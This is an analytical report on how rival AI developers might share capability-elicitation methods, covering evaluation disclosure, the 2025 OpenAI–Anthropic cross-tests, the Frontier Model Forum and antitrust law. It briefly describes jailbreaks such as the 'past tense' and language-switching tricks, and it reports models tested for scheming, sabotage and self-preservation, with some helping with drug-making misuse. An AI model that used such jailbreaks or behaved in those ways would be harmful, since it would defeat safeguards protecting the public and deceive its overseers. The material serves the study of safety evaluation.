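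The same transfer can discourage the leader from inventing the method. Suppose the method costs $15 million to develop. If the leader keeps it private and wins no new customers, it earns an extra $20 million and comes out $5 million ahead. If it pays the full cost, shares the method and loses 2% of its tasks, it ends up $11.4 million behind. The leader would do better to stay out of the joint project, or take part but hold back its best work. Laggards may also wait for someone else to pay for the research.

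A fairer division of the cost could solve this. The laggard could pay the whole $15 million and still be $9.4 million better off. The leader would then gain $3.6 million, but it would need at least $1.4 million more to prefer sharing the method to keeping it private. But a deal in which the laggard pays the leader for a better product looks much like an ordinary technology licence.

Free-riding is less of a problem when partners contribute different things. A smaller developer might know more about testing open-weight models, for example, or have experts in a field the leader has neglected. The leader also has a reason to share, because customers and governments may lose confidence in the whole industry if a rival's model enables a serious attack.

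### Safety when the gap narrows

A large gain for a lagging developer also means that its earlier safety tests had a large elicitation gap. Suppose developers must add new safeguards when a model scores 60% on a hacking test, and a shared method raises the lagging developer's score from 50% to 62%. Under its old test, the developer would have wrongly cleared the model. If the method raises the leading developer's score by only 2 points, the leader was much less likely to make the same mistake. So if lagging developers do benefit most from shared methods, their larger gains are also a strong safety reason to share with them, especially if they publish their weights.

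The drawback is that more developers may come close to the frontier, especially if the partners share methods for eliciting hacking capabilities, which carry over to products more than methods for eliciting biological capabilities do. Leaders usually discover dangerous capabilities first, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out, and can use their advantage to build defences such as tools that detect cyberattacks. They have less time for this if laggards catch up sooner. Precautions are also harder to coordinate among more developers.

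More competitors may also speed up the race. In the mathematical model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), adding AI companies makes each one race harder. But if every company immediately publishes everything it learns about capabilities, they all slow down, because none can get ahead and each still bears the risk its research creates. Joint elicitation research would involve sharing far less than that. It could make a laggard more competitive while leaving each company plenty of private research to use to get ahead.

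Better tests might also speed up rivals indirectly. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a company that can publicly warn of a dangerous capability. Such capabilities appear more often in advanced projects, so a competitor may take the warning as a sign that the company has made progress and start its own next training run sooner.

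## Sharing findings and sharing methods

Since a shared method can help a rival catch up, developers might prefer to share only their test results. One company could warn another that its own model can now break into well-defended servers, for example, without sharing the agent software that made this possible. This works only if partners can separate a finding from the method and the finding is still useful without it.

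### Four layers of an evaluation

An evaluation produces four layers of information, each more detailed than the last. The first is the conclusion about whether the model crossed a threshold. The second is the score and the conditions under which the model achieved it, such as its token budget and number of attempts. The third is a written protocol describing what the evaluators did. The fourth is the working materials they used: the prompts, scaffold code, fine-tuning data and task environments.

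Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 hacking tasks and must add safeguards if it solves 60.

| Layer | What the developer might share | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The model crossed the threshold | Test its own models sooner, tighten its security, or put more effort into hacking agents |
| Score with its conditions | 64 tasks solved, with five attempts per task and 50 million tokens per attempt | Compare its own model, and estimate what the result costs |
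| Written protocol | The agent kept notes in a file and started again whenever it got stuck, and engineers fine-tuned the model on 2,000 records of successful attacks | Rebuild the method with its own engineers and data |
| Working materials | The agent's code, the 2,000 records and the 100 tasks | Use the method within days, in tests or in products |

Under the proposal, rivals would share the conclusion and the score but keep the protocol and the working materials.

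Even a finding shared without its method has some commercial value, because a rival learns that current models can do something it may not have thought worth trying, though it still has to work out how.

How much a protocol gives away depends on the method. A description of a scaffold may be nearly as useful as its code. Hu and colleagues achieved most of Claude Code's gains with a simple imitation of commercial scaffolds. A description of fine-tuning data gives away less, because a rival who learns that the data consisted of 2,000 successful attacks still has to produce them.

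### Why a score needs its method

The main objection to keeping methods private is that nobody can judge a result without knowing how the testers got it. For example, allowing five attempts per task instead of one can raise a model's score from 20% to 67%.

Small choices in how a test is run can also hide a real difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested o3 on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI asked for a single correct option per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later asked both models to identify every correct option, which is harder, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.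 But a rival told only that o3 was no better than o1 at virology would probably have been misled.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what developers should disclose about such tests. They revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria, which cover a test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, comparisons with humans, and the interpretation of the results. It applies to chemical and biological benchmarks and rates only the reporting, so a developer could describe a bad test thoroughly and still score well.

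Three of the criteria concern elicitation. A report must identify the version of the model, describe which safeguards were on and whether testers tried to get around them, and explain how testers tried to bring out the model's full abilities. For partial credit on the third, the developer must list its methods, including how it prompted the model and sampled answers, and what tools and scaffold it used. For full credit, it must also describe any fine-tuning data, explain how it designed the prompts, and give the time or token limits and the settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. It should include sample prompts if possible.

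Full credit therefore requires disclosing much of the written protocol and perhaps a few of the working materials. This doesn't necessarily reveal anything valuable. If testers used a public scaffold, they can name it. The standard's example answer, written for an imaginary AI model, describes techniques that any competent product team would know: choosing the best of five responses, asking for step-by-step reasoning, connecting the model to scientific databases and telling it to act as a senior scientist.

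Reed and two colleagues, all of whom had worked on STREAM, used it in October 2025 to compare the model reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them independently assessed most of the tests, and all three then discussed their disagreements. Before finishing, they invited the companies to object. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partially met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven, which included the criterion on elicitation methods. Many model reports give basic information about elicitation, but none of these three gave full details.

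The companies published all three reports before STREAM existed, so they weren't trying to meet it. We also can't tell from three reports from one spring what developers disclose now, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. But they chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so other developers were probably disclosing less. They suggest that companies may have left out elicitation details because the details could help attackers or were commercially valuable.

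In such cases, STREAM lets a developer show proprietary methods or hazardous details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, instead of publishing them. The developer still gets credit if that body publicly vouches for the work.

A rival may want the method either to check a result or to repeat the test on its own model. A trusted institute can check the result for the rival and keep the method secret, but the rival can't repeat the test without the method. Suppose one company's scaffold reveals a hacking ability that another company's tests would miss. If the second company learns only that the first company's method was rigorous, its own elicitation gap stays as large as before.

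### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise a first-of-its-kind joint evaluation, and both published their results that August.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and reported the results next to those of four of its own models. The tests covered four areas:

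- whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user's requests conflict with them
- whether it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards
- whether it makes up facts
- whether it schemes, for example by deceiving people

Anthropic used simulated scenarios to test OpenAI's models for cooperation with misuse, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), sabotage and self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model seemed seriously misaligned. The o3 model behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more readily helped with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

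The companies gave each other limited access to their models. OpenAI ran all its tests of Claude through a public API, the interface that customers' software uses to send requests to a model, so it never handled the weights. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

OpenAI published its conclusions and scores, and said whether Claude's reasoning was on or off. It also published parts of its protocols. For example, it reported that its main jailbreak test used roughly 20 variations of each of 60 questions adapted from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and that the score measured how well a model resisted the most harmful tenth of the attempts. OpenAI published selected prompts, replies and passages of the models' reasoning, but not its full test sets.

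The automatic grader gave both Claude models somewhat lower jailbreak scores than o3 and o4-mini. When OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the failures, they concluded that most of this difference came from the grader, which often marked a model down for steering a request somewhere harmless instead of flatly refusing. If Anthropic had received only the scores, it might have spent weeks trying to fix a weakness that mostly didn't exist.

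Another test favored Claude because OpenAI's red team had written the prompts to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, then reused them on Claude. OpenAI acknowledged that this made Claude's strong result less surprising. Again, the score was hard to interpret without knowing where the prompts came from.

The exercise shows that two leading rivals can share scores, parts of their protocols and sample prompts. It is much weaker evidence that they would share elicitation methods. OpenAI said the aim was to explore what models tend to do, not to analyse threats in full. Neither company needed its best scaffold or training tools to test whether a chatbot flatters people. Both would have had more to lose in a joint test of how well their models could hack.

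Relations between the companies were also tense. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models.

OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but wanted more general evaluation scaffolding and more standardisation, which it thought government institutes could help provide. Anthropic has since released some of its own tools. Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test environments for other models. The company has also released the software for its automated alignment research, which other developers can use to align their own models. So developers sometimes share working code, at least when its main use is to make models better behaved.

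The two companies nearly agreed on a second round of testing in 2026, The Information reported that September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. This time their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement. According to a Chinese summary of the story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data. Even with unreleased models left out, the deal lapsed after reaching the contract stage, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*.

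### Where findings and methods run together

Publishing a score can reveal the method behind it because testers have to state the test conditions. STREAM also calls for developers to show how results change under different conditions. In its invented example, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with additional scaffolding, and 63.7% when it also gets a larger computing budget and testers take the best of five answers. A rival reading these results would learn that the scaffolding added about 5 percentage points and the extra computing about 11 more.

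If the scaffold is public, stating the test conditions gives a rival the whole method, but anyone could already download the scaffold and pay for more tokens. If the scaffold is private, the rival learns how much it helps but not how it works. Stating the conditions does save the rival the cost of finding out how much computing to buy, which could be substantial when a single test requires thousands of long runs.

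A task suite is harder to share safely, because a rival can use it for training. A set of hacking tasks with automatic grading supplies both the problems and the rewards for reinforcement learning. A company that received 100 such tasks could train its next agent on them and sell the improved agent to security firms. The tasks would also no longer be a valid test of that agent, because it would have practised on them.

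For this reason, it is safer for the owner to keep the tasks and run them on the rival's model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. But when a tester uses a rival's API, the questions still pass through the rival's servers, so the rival could save them for training. The tester could also train its own model on the answers. The promise in the 2026 draft not to keep each other's data would have covered both risks, though neither company could easily check that the other was honoring it. Publishing a single sample task is far less risky, and Reed and colleagues recommend it even for private benchmarks, with any dangerous details blacked out.

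Negative results can be as valuable as methods, even though they look like findings. Suppose a product team has six ideas for helping an agent remember its earlier steps, and each takes a month to test. If a partner reports that four of them failed, without sharing any code or prompts, the team can start with the other two and save up to four months.

A rival can't rely completely on a report that a scaffold failed, since a scaffold that fails with one model may work with another. Safety researchers also need negative results, because failed attempts to raise a low score are the best evidence that the testers tried hard. A developer could report that five other scaffolds did no better, and describe them only to an outside evaluator. Other developers would then learn how hard it had tried, but not which ideas to skip.

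Sometimes a finding is useless without the method, as when one company discovers a weakness that others need to reproduce before they can fix it. In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were most vulnerable to the "past tense" jailbreak, in which a user asks how people did something harmful in the past instead of how to do it now. OpenAI's o4-mini was also vulnerable to it and gave detailed advice on how restaurants had deceived health inspectors. Telling Anthropic only that Claude had a weakness would not have helped, but a one-sentence description of the weakness is enough to let anyone exploit it.

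Rivals have little commercial reason to hide a jailbreak from each other, since removing a model's refusals barely improves it at ordinary work. The danger is that attackers will use the jailbreak, so the sensible precaution is to tell the affected developers privately and publish only after they have fixed the problem.

The hardest case is a scaffold that reveals a serious hacking ability, because the safety reason to share the method and the commercial reason to keep it secret are both at their strongest. Other developers need to know whether their own models have the same ability, and the surest way to find out is to use the same scaffold, which might also improve their products.

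### Secrecy and shared practice

One view from 2024 is that sharing elicitation techniques seems fine from a safety perspective, but developers may keep them secret to preserve a competitive advantage. On this view, whether developers shared techniques hardly mattered while their tests used only basic ones. Sharing methods that everyone already knows brings little loss or gain to anyone.

That reasoning is weaker now. OpenAI's 2025 assurance to METR about its internal tools was useful because developers may well have powerful internal tools. Sharing such tools isn't obviously safe either, since a method that improves hacking could leak to criminals.

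Others emphasise the need for common practice. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the 2025 exercise as part of a broader question of "how the industry sets a standard for safety and collaboration" (interview summarised in OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*). McCaslin and colleagues argue that detailed reports let organisations learn from one another and improve a young science. By September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own safety standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

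These views conflict less than they seem to, because developers can mostly establish common practice without sharing their best techniques. They can agree to read transcripts, repair spurious failures, keep test questions out of training data and state their token budgets. These rules would do little to improve a product, though a strict ban on sharing methods would prohibit sharing them because they are part of the written protocol. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, already publishes guidance of this general kind.

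The distinction between findings and methods is a reasonable starting point for deciding what to share, but it doesn't reliably separate safety information from commercial information. Some findings, such as a list of failed experiments, would be valuable to a product team, while some methods, such as a set of questions about making a pathogen more dangerous, have almost no lawful market. Partners would do better to ask what the recipient could build with each item and whether the recipient could test its own model without it.

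For most items, at least one of the answers is reassuring. Partners can share scores, conditions and general testing rules widely, and can pass jailbreaks and weapons questions to a few trusted people at each company. Neither answer is reassuring for a powerful private hacking scaffold, because a rival could sell it and may also need it to find a dangerous ability in its own model. The owner could keep the code and run the scaffold on the rival's model, or an outside evaluator could do so for both companies. The rival would then learn what its model can do without receiving the scaffold, but it would have to request another test each time it trained a new model.

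## What the Frontier Model Forum publishes and what its members share

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are rivals, but they already exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. The Forum's *Publications* page lists the group's launch in July 2023 and the addition of Amazon and Meta in May 2024. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director wrote for a House subcommittee hearing that June, names all six members.

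Under the criteria on the Forum's *Membership* page, a company must publish guidelines for managing the risks of frontier models, support the Forum financially for at least three years, and show that it can develop or deploy such models at scale. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member. The Forum therefore leaves out most of the lagging developers that might gain from shared elicitation methods.

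The Forum also pays for research. According to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), it has allocated more than $10 million through a partnership with the AI Safety Fund, partly for new tests such as the Virology Capability Test. Every member can run a test built by outsiders on its own models without revealing its own methods.

### What the members have agreed to exchange

In March 2025, all the member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The Forum had spent the previous year defining its scope with the companies' experts and lawyers, as it explained in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

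- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways to corrupt a model's training data
- threats, such as who is trying to steal or manipulate a model, and how
- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with weapons, hacking and acting autonomously

The last category would cover a warning that a company's model can now break into well-defended servers. The Forum's public descriptions do not make clear whether it would also cover the scaffold the company used to discover this.

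The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, including safety evaluations, safety research, safeguards and threat detection. A company may use the information in developing a model, for example by generating training data to fix a known safety gap, but not to make a better product.

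This differs from sharing findings and withholding methods. A company could, in principle, give the others a powerful hacking scaffold, which they could run in their tests but not sell. But an engineer who has read the scaffold's code can't forget how it works. The Forum also recommends that testers work closely with post-training teams, who spend much of their time improving products, so a shared method could easily reach the people best able to misuse it commercially. The May 2026 brief mentions legal and technical protections for intellectual property but describes no audits or penalties.

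The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, meaning requests that could come from a researcher or an attacker. The Forum says the exchanges have led to concrete safety improvements, but gives no examples that an outsider could check.

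The datasets are working materials, the most detailed of the four layers of an evaluation, so members sometimes share more than conclusions. But these datasets probably test whether a model responds appropriately to an ambiguous request, which takes much less elicitation than measuring how well it can hack. The Forum's public accounts mention no exchange of scaffolds or fine-tuning recipes. Members could have exchanged them privately, but nothing published so far suggests that they have.

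### The three assessments in the April 2025 report

The Forum's main public advice on elicitation is in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 technical report that describes three ways for a developer to decide whether a model is dangerous.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one the developer has already judged safe. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks, for example, the developer may conclude that it poses no greater biological risk. If it scores about the same, the developer can apply the safeguards that made the earlier model safe. The tests are mostly automated and take a few days.

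A bottleneck assessment tests a model for a particular ability that experts believe attackers lack and would need to cause severe harm. If novices usually fail to make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory skills, testers check whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory work. The assessment can take from a few days to a couple of weeks.

In a threat simulation assessment, people or models attempt a large part of an attack under safe conditions. For example, testers might ask novices to imitate the steps in making a pathogen harmlessly, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates. The Forum considers this the most direct of the three measures, but so expensive that developers may prefer to run it periodically rather than for every model.

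The relative assessment depends heavily on past elicitation. Suppose a developer cleared an old model that scored 40% on a hacking test with a threshold of 60%, and its new model scores 38% with the same prompts, so it looks safe too. But if a better scaffold would have raised both scores to 65%, the developer has wrongly cleared both models. The Forum recommends using the same prompting techniques for every model in the comparison, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't correct this mistake.

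### "Maximal capability evaluations"

For bottleneck assessments, the Forum recommends "maximal capability evaluations", which measure what different attackers could do with a model. Testers imitate attackers ranging from people who rely on common jailbreaks to sophisticated groups that could remove a model's safety training. Like UK AISI and Redwood Research, the Forum thinks the right amount of effort depends on what the relevant attacker could realistically invest. If a new model is only slightly better than the last, the Forum thinks testers may be able to estimate the gain from elicitation using earlier results, but a bigger improvement calls for more experiments.

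For these evaluations, the Forum then recommends that testers work closely with post-training teams, who know how to get the most out of a model and can help judge which techniques an attacker might realistically use. It also recommends keeping "low-refusal" versions of the model for testing. Like helpful-only models, these have fewer safety restrictions, and testers may fine-tune them further on the dangerous ability.

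The Forum also advises testers to separate problems that are easy to fix, such as a poor prompt, from fundamental limits on what the model can do. A middle category covers limitations that a particular attacker might overcome in some situations but not consistently. These categories resemble METR's system for sorting failures, and the Forum lists METR's guidelines among its sources. But METR's middle category is trade-offs, and its guidelines explain how each category affects the score, while the Forum lets the developer decide this.

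Finally, testers should account for better elicitation techniques, which often appear soon after a model's release. They can add a safety margin to the result or treat it as valid for only a limited time.

The report also recommends testing the model the developer will release, or one very similar to it. Some developers want to test earlier snapshots from training and then check that the model has not changed much. The Forum considers these checks unreliable for now.

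### Whether a rival could build anything from this advice

As a simple test of how specific the advice is, the table shows what a competitor's engineers could build from each of three Forum recommendations.

| Recommendation | What the Forum specifies | What the engineers would still have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Work closely with post-training teams | Prompting, scaffolds and more inference compute as techniques to consider | Which prompts and scaffold to use, and how much compute |
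| Keep low-refusal models for testing | Fewer safety restrictions, possibly with extra fine-tuning | The training data and method, and how rarely the model should refuse |
| Leave room for later techniques | A safety margin, a time limit on the result, or both | The size of the margin and the length of the time limit |

The Forum gives no prompts, code, compute budgets or numbers for any of the three, and it doesn't attribute them to named companies. It refers to "some developers" and describes the whole report as a "field-wide perspective", not an account of any one organisation's methods. It names companies elsewhere, when it gives examples of tests, but it takes those examples from documents the companies had already published.

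A product team would therefore learn almost nothing from the report, because a summary of common practice leaves out whatever only one company does, which is what its competitors would most like to know.

An inexperienced safety team would learn more. For instance, a team that has tested only the public version of its model would learn that refusals may be hiding dangerous abilities. But the advice is too general to settle a close decision. Suppose a model scores 52% on a test with a threshold of 60%. A developer using a 5-point margin could release the model without new safeguards, while one using a 10-point margin couldn't. Both could fairly claim to have followed the Forum's advice.

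In its annual report, the Forum calls its technical series "the most comprehensive and in-depth resource to date" for putting frontier AI risk management into practice. This may be true of risk management as a whole, since the series also covers risk thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessments, but METR's guidelines, published a year earlier, are much more detailed on elicitation.

### Later publications

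The Forum published eight more issue briefs and four more technical reports between the April 2025 report and the end of July 2026. None has "elicitation" in its title, although several cover related topics.

The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (June 2025) listed standardised methods for assessing capabilities among the things the Forum's members were still developing. A February 2026 Forum report on advanced cyber risks covers how companies set and evaluate thresholds for hacking, and how they weigh the danger against the benefits to defenders.

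*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a brief from July 2026, reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A tester who gets a refusal in English might therefore get an answer in another language. Like other ways around refusals, switching languages would be of little use to a product team.

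### Meserole's testimony on antitrust

Meserole has described how antitrust law affects what the members discuss. His example was distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another company's model to copy its abilities. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed evidence in early 2026 that Chinese companies were doing this on a large scale. According to Just Security, Meserole testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all.

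This caution is striking because the members all want to stop distillation, and the information they would need to share has little to do with building better models. It includes signs of suspicious accounts, the networks those accounts connect from and how they behave. If lawyers hesitate to share this, they will probably hesitate more to share a scaffold that could improve a competitor's product.

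The comparison is imperfect because companies that plan together how to counter distillation may end up jointly deciding which customers to cut off, a problem that joint work on testing doesn't raise. The members have also been able to share jailbreaks under the same law.

In his written testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and he said he would not advocate specific policies. But the Forum's members would all benefit from looser rules, so they have some reason to emphasise how much the current ones restrict them.

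The testimony also shows that a Forum publication on a subject doesn't mean members talk freely about it in private. The Forum had published a brief on adversarial distillation in February 2026. Its general public advice on elicitation therefore doesn't show whether members privately share detailed information on the subject or hardly any.

### Why the advice is so general

Legal caution may explain why private exchange is limited. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not collaborating more. But the article comes from people who had developed a proposal to change the law, and employees may find it easier to blame the law than to admit that their company wants to keep its secrets.

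Legal caution is a less convincing explanation for vague publications. Reed and colleagues examined model reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each published separately, and these also lacked full details of elicitation. A company that publishes its own methods isn't making an agreement with a competitor, so antitrust law was probably not the reason for these omissions.

Trade secrecy would explain the omissions in both the companies' own reports and the Forum's, and it would also limit what the Forum can achieve through private channels. The online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggests that companies might share sensitive research more readily with each other than with the public, because this would carry less commercial risk. Private sharing may work for research that could embarrass a company, but it works much less well for a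 good scaffold, because the other members are the competitors the company most wants to hide it from.

The risk of misuse affects some of what the Forum publishes. According to the Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page, experts review all its publications on AI and cyber threats before release because the material could help attackers. The Forum also plans to privately share some tools that it considers too sensitive to release. But the risk of misuse doesn't explain why the Forum leaves out harmless details. An attacker would gain nothing from learning that a developer uses a 10-point safety margin or retests its models every three months.

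The Forum's own explanation is the state of the science. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which it published in July 2024, describes the measurement of AI safety as "relatively immature", with little scientific consensus. That uncertainty is a good reason not to set one safety margin for the whole industry. But METR and the International Network gave more specific advice despite it, and the Forum could have offered provisional numbers too.

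Six companies must also agree to anything the Forum publishes about their common practice. If one uses a 5-point margin and another a 10-point margin, both can agree to "leave room" without changing what they do.

Trade secrecy probably best explains why the Forum's advice omits details of scaffolds and fine-tuning, because companies leave these out even when they publish alone. Immature science and the need for agreement better explain the missing margins and time limits, which have little commercial value. Legal caution probably affects what the members say to each other more than what the Forum publishes.

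Better evidence could separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Legal caution | Members share much more once the government clarifies antitrust law, or early drafts contain details that lawyers removed |
| Trade secrecy | Members still withhold general scaffolds after the law is clear, but readily share weapons questions that have no commercial use |
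| Misuse risk | Members give trusted recipients a full version of the advice on dangerous subjects, and publish the harmless details |
| Immature science | Members' own testing teams use very different methods and get conflicting results from the same model |

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning may soon provide some of this evidence. They hope to launch it by early 2027 as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They modelled it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, and it would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors. An auditor can't check whether a developer has left enough room for later techniques unless the standard defines how much is enough. If three of the Forum's members can agree on such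 numbers within a year or two, the science was probably not the main obstacle.

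## How competition law treats joint work on elicitation

Neither American nor European competition law sorts agreements between rivals by whether they improve products. Courts look at what an agreement does to competition, and a better product usually helps the companies' case. The argument against joint elicitation research does sort them this way, since its last premise is that a collaboration does not count as safety collaboration if it improves products. If the law did the same, the Frontier Model Forum's members would have good reason for their caution, because a scaffold that one of them put into a product could turn a lawful safety project into an unlawful commercial one.

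### The two tests under the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law since 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would ban most business contracts, since a company that promises its chips to one buyer can't sell them to another. Courts therefore prohibit only unreasonable restraints, and they have two main ways of identifying them.

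Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without weighing their effects. The usual examples are agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). If two developers agree on a minimum price for their coding agents, a court won't consider evidence that the price was fair or that the extra money paid for safety research.

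Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or slowing innovation. The companies can reply that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can then argue that a less harmful agreement would have brought the same benefit. If both harms and benefits remain, the court weighs them against each other.

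Joint research usually falls under the rule of reason because the partners combine their work to create something. Three companies that build a scaffold together may produce one that none of them would have built alone, whereas companies that fix the price of an agent create nothing. Defendants can still lose under the rule of reason, but plaintiffs find it much harder to win.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, so government support doesn't fully protect a joint project. In September 2026, four paying users filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI development (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*, 2026). The complaint draws on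 the companies' own public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Joint testing doesn't restrict output as an agreement to slow down would, so the case may have little bearing on elicitation. But it gives lawyers a reason to worry about how rivals talk about safety in public.

### When exchanging information is itself a violation

Rivals can break section 1 of the Sherman Act without agreeing on a price. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, what they had most recently charged or quoted particular customers. The Supreme Court found the exchange unlawful because it tended to keep prices from falling. Courts have since usually judged such exchanges under the rule of reason, looking at how few companies share the market, how recent and specific the information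 is, and whether customers can see it too.

Most elicitation results are technical and have nothing to do with prices, but some give clues about them. The number of tokens an agent uses per solved task suggests what the agent costs to run, and therefore how cheaply its developer could sell it. Felstead lists projected release dates and pricing plans as sensitive, and notes that a company with access to a rival's unreleased model might infer such information.

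Suppose a joint hacking test shows that one company's unreleased agent solves 60 tasks out of 100 and its rival's solves 40. The first company now knows it can delay its release or keep its price high without much risk of losing customers. Customers might then pay more or wait longer, even though both companies only wanted a good test. The companies could avoid most of this risk by having an outside evaluator run the test and tell each company only its own score.

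Enforcers are watching for such exchanges. *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes a continued focus on sensitive information in the first quarter of the year. In April, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he wanted American AI companies to succeed but not to run "afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", quoted in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

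### The 1984 and 1993 research statutes

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, *Public Law 98-462* (1984), after supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology. The act protected joint research but left out most agreements about producing or marketing the results. The *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* (1993) extended it to joint production and related testing. The amended law could therefore cover partners who develop a scaffold together and then maintain it as a finished product, though the original might not have.

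The amended statute, the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1993), covers "theoretical analysis, experimentation, or systematic study", the development and testing of basic engineering techniques, the experimental testing of prototypes, and the exchange of research information. Trying six prompts on a model and recording which works best is experimentation. None of these categories is limited to safety research.

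A joint project under the Act gets two main benefits. First, a court can't treat making or carrying out the research contract as illegal per se, and must apply the rule of reason. Second, partners who notify the government limit the damages they could owe. A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case normally receives three times its loss (treble damages). If a joint scaffold unlawfully cost customers $100 million, the partners would normally owe $300 million. After a valid notification, they would owe $100 million, plus interest and the plaintiff's legal costs.

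The partners must file with the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, naming the parties and describing the project's nature and objectives. The government then publishes a notice that describes the work only in general terms, and the rest of the filing stays confidential. Notification therefore doesn't require partners to reveal their scaffold. It also doesn't count as approval, so either agency could still sue.

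The Act gives informal cooperation less protection. Its rule-of-reason guarantee applies to people "making or performing a contract", and its notification deadline also assumes a written agreement. Just Security argues that formal contracts often don't suit fast-moving AI security work, so notification will generally be unavailable. This argument is persuasive when an engineer needs to warn a rival about a jailbreak that night, but much less so for a six-month scaffold project, because the partners have time to sign a contract first.

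A 2004 amendment gave similar protection to standards organisations. To qualify, an organisation must follow open, balanced procedures that include due process and a right of appeal. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might meet these conditions, but the protection would mainly cover the organisation itself. Competitors who took part directly in unlawful standard-setting could still owe treble damages.

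### The guidelines withdrawn in 2024

From 2000, companies could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, in which the Justice Department and the FTC explained how they would analyse joint projects. The agencies would presume a collaboration lawful if it fell within a "safety zone". One zone covered partners with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered research projects that faced at least three other independent research efforts that could serve as close substitutes.

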